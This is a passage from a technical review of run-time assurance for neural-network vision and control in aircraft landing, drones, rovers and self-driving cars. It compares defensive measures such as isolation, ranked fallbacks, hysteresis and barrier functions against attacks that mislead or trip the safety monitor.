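- A flood of network messages made it fly in widening circles until its attitude error crossed a threshold. The monitor then switched to the safety controller, which recovered it.
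- When the attackers shut down the untrusted controller, the monitor noticed that commands had stopped arriving and switched to the safety controller.

The container added almost nothing to the processor's workload, whereas a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, used 9 to 22 percentage points of each core's capacity. But a container offers less separation because it shares the operating system's kernel with everything else. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't break out of the container, and they consider only attacks that exhaust the computer's resources. The quadcopter also flew indoors, where a motion capture system supplied its position.

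Nesti and colleagues used virtual machines for stronger separation. A small program called a hypervisor divided a wheeled rover's computer into two parts. One ran the neural network and had internet access, while the other ran the monitor, the safe controller and the motors. The monitor used LiDAR to measure the distance to walls and obstacles, and it limited the rover's speed in stages before stopping it. When the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision or a safety stop.

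The network steered using the same LiDAR distances as the monitor and used the camera only to recognise a code at the end of the corridor, so this experiment did not test a misleading scene. An attacker who falsified the LiDAR data would have misled both the network and the monitor.

Separating the two sides also took a lot of work. The researchers had to assign every sensor and port to one side, and they needed several attempts to get the two sides communicating properly. Designers of an aircraft with a shared camera would similarly have to decide which side controls the camera and which receives a copy of its images.

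Isolation prevents compromised software from disabling the monitor or tampering with its data inside the computer. This reduces undetected harm and false trips, but it can't stop induced trips. An attacker who controls the untrusted side can always shut that side down, as Chen's team did, and force the aircraft onto its fallback.

### Ranking the fallbacks

If the only fallback is a go-around, any successful attack on the vision network ends the approach. A system with several fallbacks could first try another source of navigation and go around only if that fails too.

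NASA explored this kind of design in its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which grew out of its Traveler project. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace the research back to automatic ground collision avoidance for fighters. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the NASA work raised the question of what to do when monitors recommend different actions. In 2020, Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed an initial way to settle such conflicts based on risk.

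Their work influenced the 2021 edition of F3269. The committee discussed requiring the monitor to consider whether each recovery function is available and working properly, but left this out because it thought such guidance was too specific to each design. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose among several monitors and recovery functions.

F3269 allows designers to put one run-time-assured system inside another, which suits a landing. If there were a problem with the camera, the inner system could protect the position estimate by switching to another navigation source, and the approach could continue. The outer system could protect the aircraft's path by commanding a go-around.

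In the earlier example, an attack that worked on 90% of approaches forced 27 of 30 aircraft an hour to go around. If another source could replace the camera in 80% of those cases, only about five aircraft would go around. But if the attacker could also jam or falsify that source, the number could return to 27.

The second source must not share the weakness that caused the switch. Suppose a forged satellite signal disagrees with a correct camera estimate. The monitor trips and replaces the camera with satellite navigation, so the aircraft flies the approach using the attacker's data. A false trip that would have caused only a go-around instead gives the attacker a way to crash the aircraft. With only two sources, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, so the monitor shouldn't switch to either one.

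The table shows what could go wrong with each fallback.

| Fallback for the vision network | When it helps | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The attacker has misled only the camera | Jamming or forged signals, which may also have caused the trip |
| Instrument landing system | The runway has one and the aircraft can receive it | A false radio beam |
| Inertial navigation | The attack is brief and started after a trusted position fix | Growing error, or a false position at the start |
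| Conventional vision program | The fault is particular to the neural network | A misleading scene that affects both programs |
| Go-around | The aircraft is high enough and can measure its attitude and speed | False flight data, or repeated attacks that use up fuel |

Inertial navigation could be a useful first fallback because nobody outside the aircraft can easily interfere with it. If its error grows by 0.2 metres per second, as in the earlier example, using it for 20 seconds adds 4 metres of uncertainty. Twenty seconds may be long enough for a flash of light to pass, but an aircraft on a three-degree descent at 70 m/s loses about 73 metres of height in that time, so the designer must make sure the aircraft can still go around afterwards.

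Engineers have to assure every extra fallback, and switching between sources adds cases to verify. If one source is much weaker than the others, an attacker can force the aircraft to use it by disabling the better ones.

### Letting the two layers exchange information

Run-time assurance normally keeps the network's data away from the monitor, but this can make the monitor overcautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues let the learned and verified layers of a self-driving car exchange information under certain conditions. The design extends Perception Simplex, in which a verified LiDAR program stops the car if the network misses an obstacle.

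If the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the verified layer sends back the limits that the action would break, such as the location of an obstacle, so that the learned layer can generate a new plan. The verified layer then checks the new plan and brakes the car if that plan is also unsafe. The safety proof still holds because the verified layer checks every plan before the car carries it out.

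The other link runs from the learned layer to the verified one. The network sends lane positions to the verified layer, which brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and each type of obstacle. They made the network miss every obstacle. The table gives the number of runs in which the car finished its route or had a collision.

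| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 finished, 10 collided | 10 finished, 0 collided |
| Perception Simplex | 0 finished, 0 collided | 1 finished, 0 collided |
| With lane information | 0 finished, 0 collided | 7 finished, 0 collided |

The lane information prevented most of the needless stops, but the cars that finished took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. No protected car finished when the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped.

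The team tested the other link separately in the nuPlan simulator, using a planner that could accept limits from the verified layer. The car finished 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes before it had to brake. The paper doesn't give a result for the same planner without the link, so it is unclear how much the link helped. The team did not test both links together.

### When unassured data reaches the assured side

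Lane information can also cause errors in the verified layer. If the network misplaces the lane boundary, the verified layer may treat an obstacle straight ahead as one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the verified layer use only functions that are independent of the one it is checking, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. If the verified layer used a function that feeds into the one it is checking, a single fault could cause errors in both detectors.

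They also calculate the risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. In their formulas, f₁ is the chance that the lane fault directly causes a system failure, f₂ is the chance that an unprotected obstacle fault does so, and f₃ is the chance that the lane fault corrupts the verified layer. The table gives the formulas and a worked example with invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for f₁, f₂ and f₃.

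| Design | Chance of system failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 28% |
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 55% |

Under attack, f₃ could be close to 1, because the attacker would look for a lane error that hides the obstacle from the verified layer. At f₃ = 1, the formula for Synergistic Simplex is the same as that for the network alone, so the verified layer gives no protection against this combined fault.

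Bansal and colleagues exclude such double faults from their guarantee, which assumes that lane detection is correct and that the sensors work. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, but in their test system a single network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. One misleading scene might therefore corrupt both outputs, even though neither feeds into the other.

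In a landing system, the monitor could use the link from the verified layer to send the network the part of the image where the runway should be. The network could then search there again before the aircraft gave up the approach. This might prevent some induced trips, but if the monitor's position came from a forged satellite signal, the network would search in the wrong place, and any runway it reported there would seem to confirm the false position. The monitor should therefore compare its position with an estimate the network made without the monitor's help.

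The opposite link is riskier for landing. The check on the runway's shape already uses the network's own uncertainty about each corner. That uncertainty wouldn't count as independent under Bansal's rule, because it comes from the same network being checked.

### Handing control back

A system that hands control back to the network too readily gives an attacker repeated chances to cause harm or force another switch. Hysteresis, using a stricter limit for handing control back than for taking it away, prevents rapid switching. In a pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor calculated an instability index, took control from the neural network when the index reached 1, and returned it only when the index had fallen below 0.1. Similarly, a monitor on a taxiing aircraft could take control from the network when the aircraft is 5.3 metres from the centreline and return it only when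 the aircraft is within 1 metre of the line.

However, the attack may continue after the aircraft returns to the centreline. The safer approach is to keep the network running without letting it steer, and to return control only after its estimates have agreed with independent ones for some time. Nesti's rover had a stricter rule that required a person to acknowledge a safety stop before the network could drive again.

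Limiting the number of handbacks gives an attacker fewer opportunities. For example, if each period of network control under attack carries a 1% chance of harm that the monitor misses, cutting the number of periods from ten to two lowers the total risk from about 9.6% to about 2%.

However, two brief attacks would then be enough to lock out the network. If the lockout lasted for the whole flight, an attacker near one airport could make the landing system unavailable at the next. Limiting the lockout to one runway would reduce this damage, as long as the attacker couldn't falsify the aircraft's record of where the trips happened.

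### Thresholds that vary with height

An error of 10 metres to one side matters much more at 100 feet than at 500 feet, where the aircraft has time to correct it. A threshold that tightens as the aircraft descends can therefore avoid some needless go-arounds.

In an invented example, an aircraft descends at 700 feet per minute and can move sideways at 1 m/s. The designer wants it within 2 metres of the centreline at 50 feet, and allows half of the distance that it could correct by then. The threshold at a height of H feet is

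d = 2 + ½ × 60(H − 50)/700 metres.

This gives a limit of 21 metres off-centre at 500 feet, 8.4 metres at 200 feet and 4.1 metres at 100 feet. An attack that pushes the aircraft 10 metres off-centre at 500 feet won't trip the monitor immediately. If the attack stops, the aircraft can return to the centreline and land. If the attack keeps the aircraft 10 metres off-centre, the monitor will trip at about 237 feet.

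The lower trip leaves the crew less time to respond. The height measurement also becomes a target, because a false reading of 500 feet when the aircraft is at 100 would raise the threshold from 4.1 metres to 21. The monitor should take the height from a source that the attacker can't reach, or use the lowest height consistent with its sensors. Using the lowest height is safer but lets an attacker cause false trips by making one sensor read too low.

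### Warning the next aircraft

Aircraft could automatically report each trip to controllers, giving its type, runway, time and height. Several trips at the same runway suggest a common cause, so controllers could then warn other crews and offer them a different kind of approach.

If controllers stopped vision-based approaches after two reports, perhaps three or four aircraft would go around in the first hour instead of 27, allowing for those already close to landing. In the earlier simulator study, most pilots solved the landing problem by their second approach, which suggests that a warning before the first would help.

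But this also makes it easier for an attacker to close the runway to vision-based landings, because tripping the monitors on two aircraft is now enough. An attacker who could forge the reports wouldn't have to trip any. The system therefore needs authenticated messages and a way to reopen the approach after an inspection. The warning should also include an instruction to crews not to switch off the monitor and keep using the network, because the trips may be correct.

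### Barrier functions when a sensor may be false

Control barrier functions could avoid some switches altogether, but the ordinary version needs to know the aircraft's state. If up to q sensors may be corrupt, the filter can instead require

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

for every state x that fits the readings with no more than q corrupt sensors. This is the same list of states that the set-valued monitor uses. The true state is on the list, so a command that satisfies the condition for the whole list is safe for the aircraft.

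In the taxiing example, the aircraft's two position sensors read 0 and 8 metres to the right of the centreline, and one of these readings may be false. The bounds are 10 metres on either side of the centreline. For simplicity, we assume that the sensors have no ordinary error, the filter can set the sideways speed directly, and α(h) is one tenth of h per second.

| Possible position | Greatest speed to the left | Greatest speed to the right |
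|---|---|---|
| On the centreline | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 8 metres to the right | 1.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Either one | 1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The aircraft can continue along the taxiway without anyone knowing which sensor is correct, as long as it obeys the limits in the last row. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 5.3 metres would have stopped it. The attacker can still restrict the aircraft's movement. If the false sensor reads 9.9 metres to the right, the filter allows almost no movement in that direction, so an aircraft that has drifted left can't return to the centreline.

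A compromise of this kind works less well for landing. If two sources disagree by 8 metres about the aircraft's sideways position, the filter can do no better than steer midway between them. The aircraft then touches down 4 metres off-centre, whichever source is right. In the earlier runway example, an offset that size gave a 1 in 740 chance of leaving the runway, so a go-around would be much safer.

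The VISTA flights used accurate sensors, so the closest evidence for such a filter comes from the *GUARDIAN* simulation, which covered only image changes within a known limit.

### Comparing the measures

The table lists the failures that each measure addresses, along with its evidence and its main drawback.

| Measure | Failures addressed | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | Undetected harm and false trips caused by compromised software | Pendulum experiments by Bak's and Mohan's groups | Extra hardware; no protection against a misleading scene |
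| Containers or virtual machines | The same | Chen and colleagues' quadcopter; Nesti and colleagues' rover | Complicated set-up; the attacker must not be able to break out |
| Ranked fallbacks | Go-arounds after induced and false trips | NASA design work; the benefit for landing is a calculation | More functions to assure; a fallback may use the attacker's data |
| Limits sent to the learned layer | Induced trips | Car simulation, 29 of 39 runs finished | The network's estimate may no longer be independent |
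| Learned data sent to the verified layer | False trips caused by too little context | Car simulation, 7 of 10 runs finished instead of 1 | One attack may mislead both layers |
| Hysteresis and limited handbacks | Repeated trips, and harm after control returns to the network | Pendulum and rover experiments; the limit is a calculation | A brief attack can shut the network out |
| Thresholds that vary with height | Induced and false trips early in the approach | Calculation | Later trips; the height measurement becomes a target |
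| Shared trip reports | Repeated induced and false trips at one runway | Indirect, from the simulator study | Two real or forged trips can stop vision-based approaches |
| Barrier functions for doubtful sensors | Undetected harm, and some induced and false trips | Similar filter in the *GUARDIAN* simulation | Needs a limit on the attack; poor compromises near touchdown |
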